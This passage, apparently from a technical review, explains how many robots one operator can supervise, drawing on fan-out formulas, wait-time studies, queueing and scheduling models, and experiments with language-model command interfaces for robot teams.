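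*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose operator doesn't have to write temporal logic. The system's designers use it beforehand to write the mission rules, because it can state the order in which things must happen. In a trial with real robots on a model industrial site, for example, the rules put rescuing casualties before fighting major fires. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, proposes steps that obey the rules, and the operator reviews them or asks for changes in ordinary words.

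Eighteen volunteers tried the system in simulation, and the 15 without relevant expertise took 48 seconds to plan with it, compared with 101 seconds by hand. These figures exclude the time the designers spent writing the rules, so the system saves time overall only if the rules are used for many missions.

### Commands in ordinary language

An operator who can use ordinary language doesn't have to learn a formal one, but still has to find the right words. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), people who wrote requests for others to act on spent a median of 21.2 minutes writing over six trials, or about three and a half minutes per request. They were writing for strangers and had no other robots waiting, so a supervisor would probably be much quicker. Even so, writing a clear request can take longer than many complete interactions with a robot.

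Some intentions are also hard to put into words. *Just Like This* (2026) reports an experiment in which 12 people used a graphics tool, not a robot. They completed 47 percent of trials with speech alone, 69 percent with speech and pointing, and 89 percent with a fuller system for expressing how something should be done. Only the difference between the fuller system and speech alone was statistically significant. A robot operator may have the same trouble describing a path that would be easy to draw.

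Language seems to shorten the time people spend preparing commands when the alternative is laborious. *EduSim-LLM* (2026) compares keyboard and mouse commands with typed instructions on five complex tasks for a simulated robot. Every task took more than 29 seconds of the user's time with keyboard and mouse, and less than 21 with typed instructions. These times cover only preparing and sending commands, and each task was run once per method. The programmers had also already written a library of functions for the language model to use.

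*Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) reports a mean time of 198 seconds for participants who used natural language to command robots to take apart electric-car batteries. The system planned every action as the participants intended. An expert working without the language model took 300 seconds, but one time from a different person isn't enough to show how much time language saved.

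If the software misunderstands a command, the operator has to repeat or correct it. In *Gesture First, LLM-Assisted Voice Complement* (2025), participants controlled a robot by gesture and voice and sometimes had to repeat commands that the system hadn't recognised. The recorded task times include these repetitions but don't separate them. The paper concludes that its voice control was not yet fast or reliable enough for precise, urgent work.

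A plausible plan with a hidden error is worse, because the operator may not notice it in time. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a human check helps. Ten drone operators each ran ten simulated missions with each of four methods, 400 in all. In each mission, three drones had to map a disaster area, find survivors and keep up a radio link, and a single collision or lost link meant failure. The last column divides the mission time by the success rate, which gives a rough average time per success if operators can repeat failed missions.

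| Method | Success | Mission time | Time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator writes the code | 87% | 1,295 s | 1,489 s |
| Basic language model | 11% | 393 s | 3,573 s |
| Improved system, plan unchecked | 62% | 387 s | 624 s |
| Improved system, plan checked | 94% | 463 s | 493 s |

Checking the plan added 76 seconds to a mission but raised the success rate by 32 percentage points, so it reduced the time per successful mission. Half of the failures with unchecked plans came from dangerous wind zones that appeared only after the first minute, so checking may have helped partly because operators had newer information than the planner. The results table shows a lower workload with checks than without, but the text describes an increase, so it's unclear how tiring the checks were.

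When Chen and colleagues also removed the human check from their system, planning time fell from 15.2 seconds to 2.5, but the quality score fell from 9.8 to 5.9 and the number of finished tasks from 97.6 to 57.4. The check may not account for all of the 12.7 seconds saved, because planning also took only about four seconds when they removed the system's store of background knowledge instead. In their largest simulation, with 40 robots, the operator made 140 inputs in 11 minutes, an average of one every 4.7 seconds, most often to identify or verify what the robots had found.

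None of these experiments shows that language shortens the whole interaction for someone who already has a good map interface. Ji and colleagues compared their system with writing computer code, which few supervisors would do during a rescue, and their mission times include the flights. In *Chat with UAV* (2025), 20 people compared language control with a conventional ground station by judging video clips, without giving any commands themselves. Depending on the task, 11 to 16 of them preferred language. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) presents a system for commanding several drones in language but involved no human participants, so its benefits for operators are untested. The survey *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) found no system whose developers had measured how the operator's mental load changes as the robot team grows.

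In the warehouse, language might be slower for a single detour. Suppose the operator takes two seconds to decide on the goal and three to say "go around the fallen shelf and finish the aisle". The software takes three seconds to plan a route, and the operator takes four to check it and one to accept it. The total is 13 seconds, two more than planning and entering the route by hand. The operator could save much more than those two seconds by adding "and do the same at any other fallen shelf", because each visit this avoids would have taken 28 seconds. This works only if the robot can be trusted to recognise a fallen shelf.

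## Working out how many robots one operator can handle

The warehouse operator can look after six robots only if they need help one at a time, 28 seconds apart, and the operator notices each one at once. If two robots get stuck together, one has to wait while the operator helps the other. If the operator overlooks a stuck robot for a minute, that robot loses a minute of work, even if the operator had time to help it. The basic formula, FO = 1 + NT / IT, has no term for either delay.

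### Three kinds of waiting

Cummings and Mitchell distinguish three reasons why a vehicle that needs help has to wait:

- **Interaction wait:** the operator is already attending to the vehicle but has not yet found and communicated a solution.
- **Queue wait:** the operator is busy with another vehicle.
- **Awareness wait:** the operator has lost situation awareness and doesn't know that the vehicle needs help.

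The interaction wait is already part of interaction time. The other two together make up the wait time, WT, which Cummings and Mitchell add to the formula:

FO = 1 + NT / (IT + WT)

If each warehouse robot waits 28 seconds before the operator attends to it, fan-out falls from 6 to 1 + 140 / (28 + 28) = 3.5.

The revised formula treats waiting as if it used up the operator's time. That is reasonable for an awareness wait if the operator is idle. During a queue wait, however, the operator is helping another robot, and the formula already counts that help as interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as a more conservative upper limit, not as an accurate prediction of team size.

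### The experiment with four aircraft

To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. The aircraft flew planned routes by themselves. The operator changed the plans when something unexpected happened, armed and fired the weapons, and answered questions from a simulated commander. Nine of the participants were officers or officer cadets, and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated unmanned aircraft in service.

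Three people used each of four displays:

- **Manual:** a table of targets, arrival times and the next action due.
- **Passive:** the same information on a coloured timeline that reached 15 minutes ahead.
- **Active:** the timeline, with highlights where several aircraft would need the operator at once and suggestions for avoiding this, such as moving a target's deadline.
- **Superactive:** the timeline, with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

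After at least 90 minutes of training and a qualifying test, everyone completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13. The software logged the waits:

| Wait | What counted | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | From selecting an aircraft in trouble to sending a solution | 81.5 s | 57.6 s |
| Queue | Several aircraft needed help, and the operator went straight from one to the next | 35.0 s | 43.4 s |
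| Awareness | An aircraft needed help, and the operator was doing nothing | 263.7 s | 239.7 s |

Interaction waits were shorter with the two more automated displays. Queue and awareness waits were longer in the busier session. Awareness waits made up 63 percent of all waiting in the calmer session and 72 percent in the busier one.

With the times from the busier session, the revised formula gave capacity estimates 36 to 67 percent lower than the basic formula did. The 36 percent drop was for the superactive display, whose operators had to intervene on weapons only for exceptions. In the warehouse, a 36 percent drop would correspond to a wait of about 21 seconds per visit, and a 67 percent drop to a wait of almost two minutes.

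Adding any wait to the denominator lowers the result, so the drop alone doesn't show that the revised formula is right. Everyone had four aircraft, so the experiment could not show whether people would have done better with two or three. With only three people per display, the differences between displays are uncertain. The stronger finding is that operators left aircraft in trouble for a long time while apparently doing nothing, whichever display they used.

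### Why lost awareness cost the most

A queue wait ends when the operator finishes with the other vehicles, but an awareness wait lasts until the operator happens to look at the right aircraft or something draws attention to it. Some participants forgot to fire at a target and left the aircraft circling. Others let an aircraft fly into a danger area.

The active display was meant to prevent overload, but its users had longer queue waits in the busier session than users of the superactive display, and longer awareness waits too. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, report that the active display produced the worst performance of the four displays. Its users tried to perfect the schedule for all the aircraft instead of dealing with the immediate future, and became overwhelmed. The superactive display did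 best on several measures, but its users more often let an aircraft destroy a friendly target, despite their shorter waits.

The measure may also exaggerate the loss of awareness. An operator who has noticed a problem and is considering what to do before selecting the aircraft looks the same as one who hasn't noticed it. For the same reason, Cummings and Mitchell could not separate the time people needed to reorient themselves from the rest of the interaction wait.

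### The 70 percent limit

Another way to set a limit is by utilization, the share of working time in which an operator is busy with a task. Cummings and Mitchell write that performance gets significantly worse when people are busy more than 70 percent of the time. They cite earlier studies for the figure, including one by Cummings and Guerlain on operator capacity, and do not test it with their four aircraft. Each warehouse robot takes up a sixth of the operator's time, so a 70 percent limit would allow four robots.

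Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a reason to leave some slack. Suppose the warehouse robots stop whenever they need help, and the operator helps them in the order in which they stopped. Visits still average 28 seconds and neglect times 140, but both vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). The standard model for a fixed number of machines and one repairer then gives these averages:

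| Robots | Operator busy | Wait before help | Robots working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 18 s | 3.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 28 s | 3.6 |
| 6 | 81% | 40 s | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 73 s | 4.6 |
| 10 | 98% | 117 s | 4.9 |

In the model, waits grow steadily, with no sudden change at 70 percent. If performance drops sharply there, the cause must be something the model leaves out, such as hurried decisions or missed problems. The 70 percent limit is therefore best used as a rule of thumb.

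The table also shows that wait time depends on team size, which is a problem for the revised formula. The formula gives a fan-out of 4.0 with the 18-second wait measured in a team of four, but 3.1 with the 40-second wait measured in a team of six. A designer should not assume that waits measured in one team will be the same in another.

### Teams larger than fan-out

In simulations at Carnegie Mellon University, described in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, Mau (2007) found that the largest team one person could manage was never smaller than the basic fan-out and was sometimes larger. The size depended on how much interaction and neglect times varied and on the order in which the operator helped the robots. On this account, basic fan-out is a lower limit on the largest team, whereas Cummings and Mitchell consider it too high.

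Much of the disagreement comes down to whether a robot can wait. If it can, one cycle lasts IT + NT + WT, of which the operator is needed only for IT. The number of robots the operator has time for is then

N = 1 + (NT + WT) / IT

A 28-second wait raises this number from six to seven but lowers the revised fan-out to 3.5. Both results are correct, because the first counts the robots an operator can eventually serve, while the second penalises a team for every second a robot spends below its threshold.

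The seventh robot doesn't get any more work done, though, if the robots stand still while they wait and during visits. Each of the seven works for 140 of every 196 seconds, so five are working on average. With six robots and no waiting, each works for 140 of every 168 seconds, so the average is also five. An extra robot may still be useful as a spare or because it can reach another part of the building. A planetary rover can usually stand still safely, but an aircraft approaching enemy defences cannot.

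### Which robot to help first

If robots have to wait, the order in which the operator helps them affects how much work they lose. In *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control*, Mau and Dolan give the example of two robots that call for help at the same time, one needing 10 units of time and the other 5. If the operator starts with the longer repair, the robots are down for 10 and 15 units, or 25 in total. Starting with the shorter one reduces the total to 5 + 15 = 20.

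It is harder to decide when the second call comes during the first repair. Let the repairs take *a*₁ and *a*₂, let the second call come Δt after the first, and suppose that an interrupted repair has to start again from the beginning. Then the total downtime is

- 2*a*₁ + *a*₂ − Δt if the operator finishes the first repair, and
- *a*₁ + 2*a*₂ + Δt if the operator interrupts it.

Interrupting is better only if *a*₁ is greater than *a*₂ + 2Δt. By this rule, too, a warehouse operator who gets a second call 15 seconds into a visit should finish the visit first, because 28 is less than 28 + 30.

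Mau and Dolan built a scheduling algorithm on this rule. When more than two robots are waiting, it mostly puts the shortest repairs first. In simulations with a neglect time of 180 units, it reduced downtime by about 30 to 36 percent in large teams with similar repairs, compared with helping robots in order of arrival. With a mix of short, medium and long repairs, the reduction was 50 to 54 percent.

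They also counted how many of 25 robots the operator could help within one neglect time:

| Average repair times | NT / IT | In order of arrival | With the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All about 15 | 12 | 10.9 | 11.6 |
| 5, 25 or 45 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 11.1 |
| 5, 45 or 85 | 4 | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| 5, 85 or 165 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 6.5 |

An operator can't sustain the large gains in the last three rows, so these counts don't show that one person could permanently manage a team of that size. If repairs average 25 units, an operator can complete at most 7.2 per 180 units in the long run. The algorithm reaches 11.1 by doing the short repairs first and leaving the long ones for later.

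The simulations also assume that each robot can accurately report how long its repair will take, that all repairs are equally important, and that the operator follows the schedule. No human operator took part. A real robot may report that it needs a short repair when it has a broken wheel, and an urgent long repair should not wait behind several trivial short ones.

A robot can sometimes avoid the queue by trying to solve its own problem. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) describes robots that learn when to wait for the operator and when to carry on alone. This reduced the team's idle time by up to 68 percent compared with a first-come, first-served queue that every robot joined. Carrying on alone makes most sense when a failed attempt does little harm, since a robot that digs itself deeper into mud will need more of the operator's time later.

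### How well operators divide their attention

An operator may have enough time for every robot and still help the wrong one. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, therefore propose measuring how the operator allocates attention separately from interactions and neglect. Their measures include how long the operator takes to choose a robot, how long robots wait because the operator has lost awareness, and how often the operator chooses the best robot to help. They estimated the last measure by simulating different orders of service and comparing the operator's choices with the best order they found.

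They had 12 people run teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. The robots had eight minutes to fetch objects from an unfamiliar maze and get out before it "blew up". The operator assigned destinations and, each time a robot reached an object, found a named city on a map. This map task stood in for interpreting sensor data. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots left behind.

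Teams collected more objects as they grew to six robots, but teams of eight collected no more than teams of six. Teams of six and eight also lost more robots than smaller teams. Crandall and Cummings put the actual fan-out at between four and six robots. Operators chose the best robot less often as teams grew.

Interaction time hardly changed with team size and was about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two. Neglect time rose sharply, partly because people with two robots kept correcting routes that looked odd, while people with eight left them alone and also sent robots deeper into the maze. Neglect time depended on how busy the operator was as well as on the robot, so measuring it with a small team was a poor basis for predictions about larger ones.

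Crandall and Cummings compared four ways of predicting fan-out:

| Method | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Average number of active robots | Rose with the size of the measured team, reaching about 4 with eight robots |
| 1 + NT / IT | Rose with the size of the measured team, reaching 4 to 6 with six and eight robots |
| 1 + NT / (IT + WT) | About the same from every team size, but too low |
| Performance under attention and neglect | 3 from teams of two, four and eight, and 5 from teams of six |

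Including wait times made the predictions more consistent, perhaps because longer waits in larger teams offset the longer neglect times. But consistently low predictions would lead a designer to give operators fewer robots than they could handle. Crandall and Cummings had more success with a simulation that used the whole range of measured times instead of the averages. Its predictions followed the actual trends in objects collected and robots lost, though they were slightly pessimistic and less accurate for teams much larger or smaller than the measured one.

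In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) split neglect time into how long a robot can work unaided and how long the operator believes it can. They found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people manage, and that fan-out falls as these two times diverge. An operator who checks on a robot too early therefore loses capacity in the same way as one who gives it commands that are too short.

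In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (2011), Crandall, Cummings and colleagues used the same kind of maze to test whether software could remedy operators' poor choices by deciding where they should look. In a first experiment, operators with eight robots tended to send too many into the maze and then had to rush them out in the last minute. Only three of the 16 participants kept some robots out of the maze, even though this would have improved the average score. A model predicted that attending to the robots in a better order would raise the score by nearly three points.

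In a second experiment, 12 people chose the next robot themselves, received recommendations, or let the software choose. The scores did not differ significantly. Interactions took about 1.6 seconds longer when the software chose than when people chose for themselves, apparently because people sometimes needed more time to understand why they were looking at that robot. The model was based on a constant interaction time, but its predictions agreed with the results once the researchers entered the longer times.

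### Robots that have to work together

These formulas assume that each robot has its own task. If two robots carry a long beam together, the operator has to attend to both and keep them aligned. One measure of this coordination demand is the share of one robot's neglect time that the operator has to spend on the robots working with it.

Suppose the operator needs 28 seconds for each of the two robots and another 28 to line them up. During the first robot's neglect time of 140 seconds, the operator spends 56 seconds on the second robot and the alignment, so coordination demand is 40 percent. The other 84 seconds are enough for three independent robots, which makes a team of five instead of six. If all the robots work in such pairs, each pair takes up half of the 168-second cycle, so the operator can manage only two pairs. When one robot in a pair waits, its partner probably must stop as well,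 so twice as much work is lost.

Cooperation can also save attention, as it did when operators in the earlier maze experiment stationed their robots in different areas. A single command to a whole group can save more. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, extends the new fan-out model to such commands and finds that very large teams need them. But with group commands, operators see less of what individual robots are doing and have less control over them. An operator could send six warehouse robots into six aisles with one command, but would still have to attend separately to a robot stuck behind a fallen shelf.

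### Estimating and testing a team size

A designer can use these methods together, starting with a rough estimate and correcting it by trial:

1. **Decide how long a robot can wait.** For a warehouse robot that stops safely, the limit may be set by lost work. For an aircraft, it may be set by fuel or nearby danger. Robots with different limits need different priorities.
2. **Measure a team of roughly the expected size.** The log should record when each robot first needs help, when the operator selects it and when it is working again. If the operator was busy with another robot, the delay is a queue wait. If not, it is probably an awareness wait, and a better alert may shorten it.
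3. **Calculate a range.** In the warehouse, the basic formula gives six robots and the 70 percent limit gives four. If the average wait must stay below 30 seconds, the queueing table allows five. Robots that have to coordinate need a lower estimate.
4. **Simulate the variation.** A simulation should use the measured spread of interaction and neglect times and include periods when several robots fail together. The designer should look at the longest waits as well as the average, because one long wait may be enough to lose a robot.
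5. **Try several team sizes.** Here that means at least four, five and six robots, with operators who have practised and a score that includes damage and missed work. In *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (2008), a simulated search-and-rescue team did better with eight robots than with four, but worse with twelve. A trial with only four and twelve would have missed the best of the three sizes.
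6. **Measure again after any change.** Between their two experiments, Crandall and colleagues upgraded a computer, which made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive. The average time for finding a city fell from 20 seconds to 15, which was a large part of the reason why the model's first predictions did not match the results.

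## Testing whether cognitive time becomes the limit as autonomy improves

If engineers improve the warehouse robots so that they can work alone for 1,400 seconds instead of 140, the interface designer has to decide whether faster video and quicker controls are still worth buying. They won't be worth much if cognitive time has become the limit.

The precise claim is that as neglect time (NT) grows, removing system time raises fan-out (FO) by a smaller and smaller percentage. This is a stronger claim than Olsen and Goodrich's view that most of an interaction is mental effort. In the warehouse, thinking takes 18 of the 28 seconds, but the other 10 are still well worth removing.

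### What the basic formula predicts

Because the formula FO = 1 + NT / IT uses total interaction time (IT), a second of waiting lowers fan-out as much as a second of thinking. Without any system time, IT would fall from 28 seconds to 18. Fan-out would rise from 6 to 8.8 with the old robots and from 51 to 78.8 with the improved ones, gains of 46 and 54 percent. So if system time and cognitive time stay the same as robots become more autonomous, faster equipment becomes slightly more valuable, contrary to the claim.

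The claim needs a further premise, for example that cognitive time grows with the number of robots. As an illustration with invented numbers, let system time stay at 10 seconds and let cognitive time be 12 + FO seconds, which is 18 seconds for six robots. Then IT is 22 + FO, and the formula becomes

(FO − 1)(22 + FO) = NT

Solving this for FO gives the lower half of the table:

| Cognitive time | Neglect time | Fan-out | Fan-out without system time | Gain |
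|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 18 s | 140 s | 6 | 8.8 | 46% |
| | 1,400 s | 51 | 78.8 | 54% |
| | 14,000 s | 501 | 778.8 | 55% |
| 12 + FO seconds | 140 s | 6 | 8 | 33% |
| | 1,400 s | 28.6 | 32.5 | 13% |
| | 14,000 s | 108.4 | 113 | 4% |

The claim holds when cognitive time grows. The gain from perfect equipment shrinks from a third to almost nothing, and better robots also add less than they would if cognitive time stayed constant. When neglect time (NT) is very large, the left side of the equation is close to FO², so fan-out grows only with the square root of NT. If robots can work alone a hundred times as long, an operator can then supervise only about ten times as many.

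The benefit of removing system time depends heavily on how fast cognitive time grows. If only the four seconds for choosing a robot grow, and only with the logarithm of team size, an operator can supervise 44 of the improved robots. Removing system time raises this to 61, a gain of 39 percent. In this case, faster equipment is still a good investment even though the operator's thinking takes longer in larger teams.

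System time could also grow with the team, for instance if all the robots share one link. If system time is 4 + FO seconds and cognitive time stays at 18, IT is again 22 + FO and fan-out with the improved robots is again 28.6, but removing system time would now raise it to 78.8. A designer who sees fan-out level off therefore can't conclude that cognitive time is the cause.

Cognitive time might grow because the operator has more robots to monitor, the problems that still need a person are harder, and the operator's knowledge of each robot is more out of date after longer away from it.

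### More robots to monitor

The best sign that monitoring takes longer in larger teams comes from Olsen and Wood's speed test. With slower "bounce" robots, fan-out was higher, and interaction effort (IE), the estimate of interaction time, rose by about 0.35 for each additional robot. But IE is in effect the average time between commands, so the rise may only reflect people giving commands faster when fast robots kept stopping. With the "simple" robots, IE was instead highest when fan-out was lowest.

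The "plan" robots are harder to reconcile with steady growth in IE. With fewer obstacles, people kept about nine of these robots working instead of five, yet IE fell slightly, to 2.69. If the trend for the bounce robots continued to nine robots, IE would be about 5.1, with about 3.2 coming from the number of robots alone. Easier planning can't explain the whole gap, because 3.2 is already more than the 2.69 that Olsen and Wood measured. Either the growth levels off or the speed of the bounce robots caused some of that growth.

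In the experiment by Crandall and Cummings, interactions were about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two. This is evidence against growth in cognitive time, but it covers only part of that time, because their definition of interaction time excludes the time an operator takes to decide which robot to help. The interface also detected much of what operators would otherwise have had to notice themselves. A warning beside a robot's button showed that the robot had reached its goal, had arrived at an object, was carrying an object without orders to leave, or was still in the maze in the last minute without such orders. An operator who had read the warning already knew roughly what the robot needed.

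The operators did choose the right robot less often in larger teams. With eight robots and an eight-minute deadline, they had little room to take longer over each choice, so the extra difficulty may have made their decisions worse instead of slower. They also lost robots because they misjudged how fast the robots moved or how long the map task would take, and measuring interaction time alone would not detect any of these errors.

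### Harder problems left for the operator

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic argument that automation makes the remaining work harder. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, where automatic controls run the process and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator responsible for whatever they could not work out how to automate, often an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support.

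Bainbridge also argues that people become less able to do these tasks. Skilled process operators move a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, but this skill fades without practice. An operator who is out of practice may make the process swing around its target and then have trouble telling whether the plant or the correction is at fault. Operators also find it harder to recall how the process behaves if they seldom use that knowledge. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

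Automation can also hide a fault until it is serious. A controller that keeps correcting for a slow leak holds the readings steady until it can no longer compensate. A warehouse robot might steer against a dragging wheel for an hour and alert the operator only when the wheel jams.

The average problem becomes harder because the easy ones have disappeared. Separately, the same hard problem takes longer because the operator is out of practice or learns of it late. These two effects have very different consequences for fan-out.

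Suppose that, of every ten problems in the warehouse, eight need 10 seconds of thought and two need 50. The average is 18 seconds, as before. If the robots learn to solve the eight easy ones, average cognitive time rises to 50 seconds and interaction time to 60, but each robot works for 700 seconds between problems instead of 140. Fan-out rises from 6 to 12.7 (1 + 700 / 60). Removing system time would now raise fan-out by only 18 percent, so cognitive time has become more of a limit, even though no problem has become harder and the operator can supervise about twice as many robots.

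If lack of practice doubles the thinking time for the hard problems to 100 seconds, fan-out falls from 12.7 to 7.4. It drops back to 6 only if those problems take 130 seconds of thought, 2.6 times as long as before. Loss of skill could easily cancel most of the benefit of autonomy here, but it would have to be severe to cancel all of it.

Bainbridge gives no timings to show how severe the loss is. Her examples come from plants and flight decks, where the operator often can't stop the process to think, whereas a warehouse robot can usually wait. But nearly thirty years later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persist.

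As remedies, she suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise in a simulator. She concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because their operators get so little practice on the job. The time spent on this practice and training isn't counted in IT, and neither is the time engineers spend on the reprogramming that Olsen and Goodrich describe.

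### Older knowledge of each robot

Bainbridge also reports that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They built up predictions and decisions that would be useful later, more than a list of current readings. Someone who has to take over an automated plant quickly must act without this background.

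If the time to catch up grew in proportion to neglect time, more autonomy would soon stop helping. Suppose cognitive time stays at 18 / 140 of neglect time. The operator then needs 180 seconds of thought per visit to the improved warehouse robots, and fan-out is 1 + 1,400 / 190, or 8.4. Fan-out could never exceed 8.8, however long the robots can work alone.

The time an operator needs to catch up seems unlikely to grow without limit, though. Once everything the operator remembers about a robot is out of date, a longer absence can't make the memory any worse. In Crandall's mazes, people caught up about equally fast after 10, 20 or 30 seconds away. But the absences were short and the display showed nearly everything that mattered, so the result may not hold for a robot that has made an hour's worth of decisions. Even then, the operator would need to know only the decisions that affect the next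 command.

Cummings and Mitchell expected operators to lose the least awareness with the "passive" and "active" displays, because these would keep them involved. But in the busier session, awareness waits were longer with the active display than with the more automated "superactive" one. Across all four displays, automation had no significant effect on these waits, though the groups were too small to rule one out. The result does suggest that operators can be busy with the interface without being well informed about the vehicles.

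Cummings and Mitchell also think that operators who lose awareness less often will probably reorient faster when they return to a vehicle, but they could not test this.

### When autonomy saves thinking

More capable robots can also reduce the time the operator spends thinking. Cummings and Mitchell expected more autonomy to reduce interaction time, and in their experiment it did. In Olsen and Wood's first competition, the more capable robots did not raise IE.

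This is a problem for the claim, at least where the robots' limits are as simple as they were in those mazes. A person looking at the map could presumably see at a glance the large dead ends that trapped the plan robots. A problem that is too hard for a robot may be easy for a person, so when robots handle the problems they can solve, the ones left for the operator are not necessarily difficult.

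Morfopoulos, McHenry and Matthies, of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, drove a robot through an easy and a hard urban course, four times each. They steered it remotely in half of the runs and used more autonomous behaviours in the rest. Autonomy reduced the time spent interacting with the control station by 40 to 70 percent, but the user's attention stayed on the station, so the user was not free to look after another robot. A designer who counted only the time spent on the controls would greatly overestimate how much capacity autonomy had freed.

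The kind of thinking the robot takes over also matters. In the illustration with growing cognitive time, if the improved robots diagnose their own faults and save the operator six seconds per visit, fan-out rises from 28.6 to 30.9. If better monitoring software instead halves the growth, so that cognitive time is 15 + FO / 2 seconds, the operator saves no time with six robots, but fan-out with the improved robots rises to 34.2. A trial with a small team would therefore favour self-diagnosis, although the monitoring software would help more with a large team.

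Software that chooses the robot for the operator could eliminate that growth, but it has a poor record so far. Lewis and colleagues conclude that good guidance sometimes fails because people have trouble following it as presented.

### One command for several robots

An operator can avoid much of the growth by directing robots as a group. Goodrich and colleagues distinguish a "sequencing" style, in which the operator attends to robots one after another, from a "playbook" style, in which the operator gives an instruction, or play, to a whole group that then coordinates itself. The operator must still choose the play, decide which robots take part and notice when it fails.

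An experiment tested both styles with 11 people whose three simulated robots had to tag three opponents in a maze. To tag an opponent, two robots had to be close to it at the same time. At times, people had to play Tetris, and while playing they could not see or direct their robots. The five versions of the system ranged from direct steering to robots that wandered, followed opponents and freed themselves without orders. In two versions, people could also send the whole team to a point with one command.

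Few people used the group command when the robots stopped on arrival, but more did when the robots automatically went on to search or follow an opponent. Compared with the best version without group commands, the robots in this version found opponents less often while people were directing them, but much more often during the interruptions. Goodrich and colleagues infer that people spent more of each interaction planning, and that their plans worked better afterwards. If so, group commands increased the cognitive share of interaction time but were still worthwhile.

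In another of their experiments, 30 people planned routes for three robots that had to reach different places at coordinated times. Some displays let people set arrival times or the acceptable risk for the team, and software then found the paths. Another let them change the path of one robot while the others adjusted. People rated the path display significantly harder to use and chose riskier plans with it. They decided faster with it only when some areas were forbidden, and otherwise speed did not differ significantly between displays. So letting the operator control what the group should achieve can be better than letting them control how each robot moves, though the experiment tested planning before a mission, not rescuing a stuck robot.

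When the warehouse operator can command the whole team at once, the size of the team depends mainly on how long it takes to help stuck robots. Suppose four fifths of the original robots' visits only assign the next aisle, and one 28-second command can now do this for the whole team in every 168-second cycle. The remaining fifth are visits to individual robots that are stuck. Each robot then takes up an average of 5.6 seconds of the operator's time per cycle, so the operator can supervise (168 − 28) / 5.6, or 25 robots. If the group command took no time at all, the number would rise only to 30, but if helping stuck robots took twice as long, it would fall to 12.5. Visits to stuck robots are also the ones in which the operator has the most to work out.

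### Better joint work instead of more autonomy

Fan-out falls as interaction time rises, so by this measure the ideal robot would never need interaction. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) object in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* that people and machines often depend on each other's work, and that more autonomy can make such teams worse. A machine that works alone may become opaque, meaning that its human partner no longer knows what it is doing or will do next.

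They had 24 students each play a simulated game with a software partner. The two had to find coloured blocks in nine rooms and deliver them in a fixed order, but neither could see the other or look into other rooms. The partner never made mistakes in its own tasks and had four levels of autonomy:

- **Level 1:** the student ordered every step, such as going to a room or picking up a block.
- **Level 2:** one order could combine several steps.
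- **Level 3:** the student chose a colour, and the partner searched for it or delivered it.
- **Level 4:** the student told the partner to achieve the goal, and it did everything else itself.

As autonomy increased, students gave fewer orders and found the partner less demanding, but they also felt less aware of what it was doing. The partner was idle less, but the team did not clearly finish sooner. Average completion time was shortest at level 3, though the differences between levels were not statistically significant. Johnson and colleagues point out that the highest level was not the fastest for 83 percent of students. This is weak evidence, because if all four levels were equally good, we would expect about 75 percent by chance.

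The errors are more convincing evidence. At level 4, the two players more often held blocks of the same colour, so one of them was wasting effort, and the partner blocked the student's way into a room far more often than at any other level. Five of the ten lost blocks were lost at level 4, although ten is a small number. When asked which team performed best, 63 percent of students chose level 3 and 17 percent chose level 4. One student liked that level 3 was "automatic, but still have control".

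Johnson and colleagues conclude that in complex and uncertain tasks, the ability to work with others may be worth more than the ability to work alone. Their experiment supports only part of this argument, that autonomy without coordination can cause trouble. They deliberately gave the partner no way to report anything except a finished task. A level 4 partner that also said which block it was fetching might well have performed best, but they did not test one. The students also worked with only one agent, so the experiment did not measure how much time a supervisor of many robots would need to follow such reports.

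Bainbridge similarly recommended that when operators have to check a computer's decisions, the computer should decide by methods and at a pace they can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. In the warehouse, a robot might take a slightly longer route because the operator can predict it. The longer route adds a few seconds of driving, but it may save the operator more than that when the robot gets stuck.

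Joint work matters most when tasks depend on each other. Six robots in six separate aisles need little coordination, and more autonomy will probably help them more than frequent messages. If two robots share an aisle, or a robot shares one with a person picking goods, the task includes knowing what each intends to do.

### Finding out which part limits a system

The designer should first check that the operator is busy. An idle operator probably has overlooked a robot or has too little to do, and neither is a problem with interaction time.

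If the operator is busy, the next step is to log system and cognitive time with different team sizes and different robots. The log should include the time for choosing a robot. A trial could combine four and eight robots with short and long neglect times:

| What grows | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| System time, in larger teams | Shared link or crowded screen |
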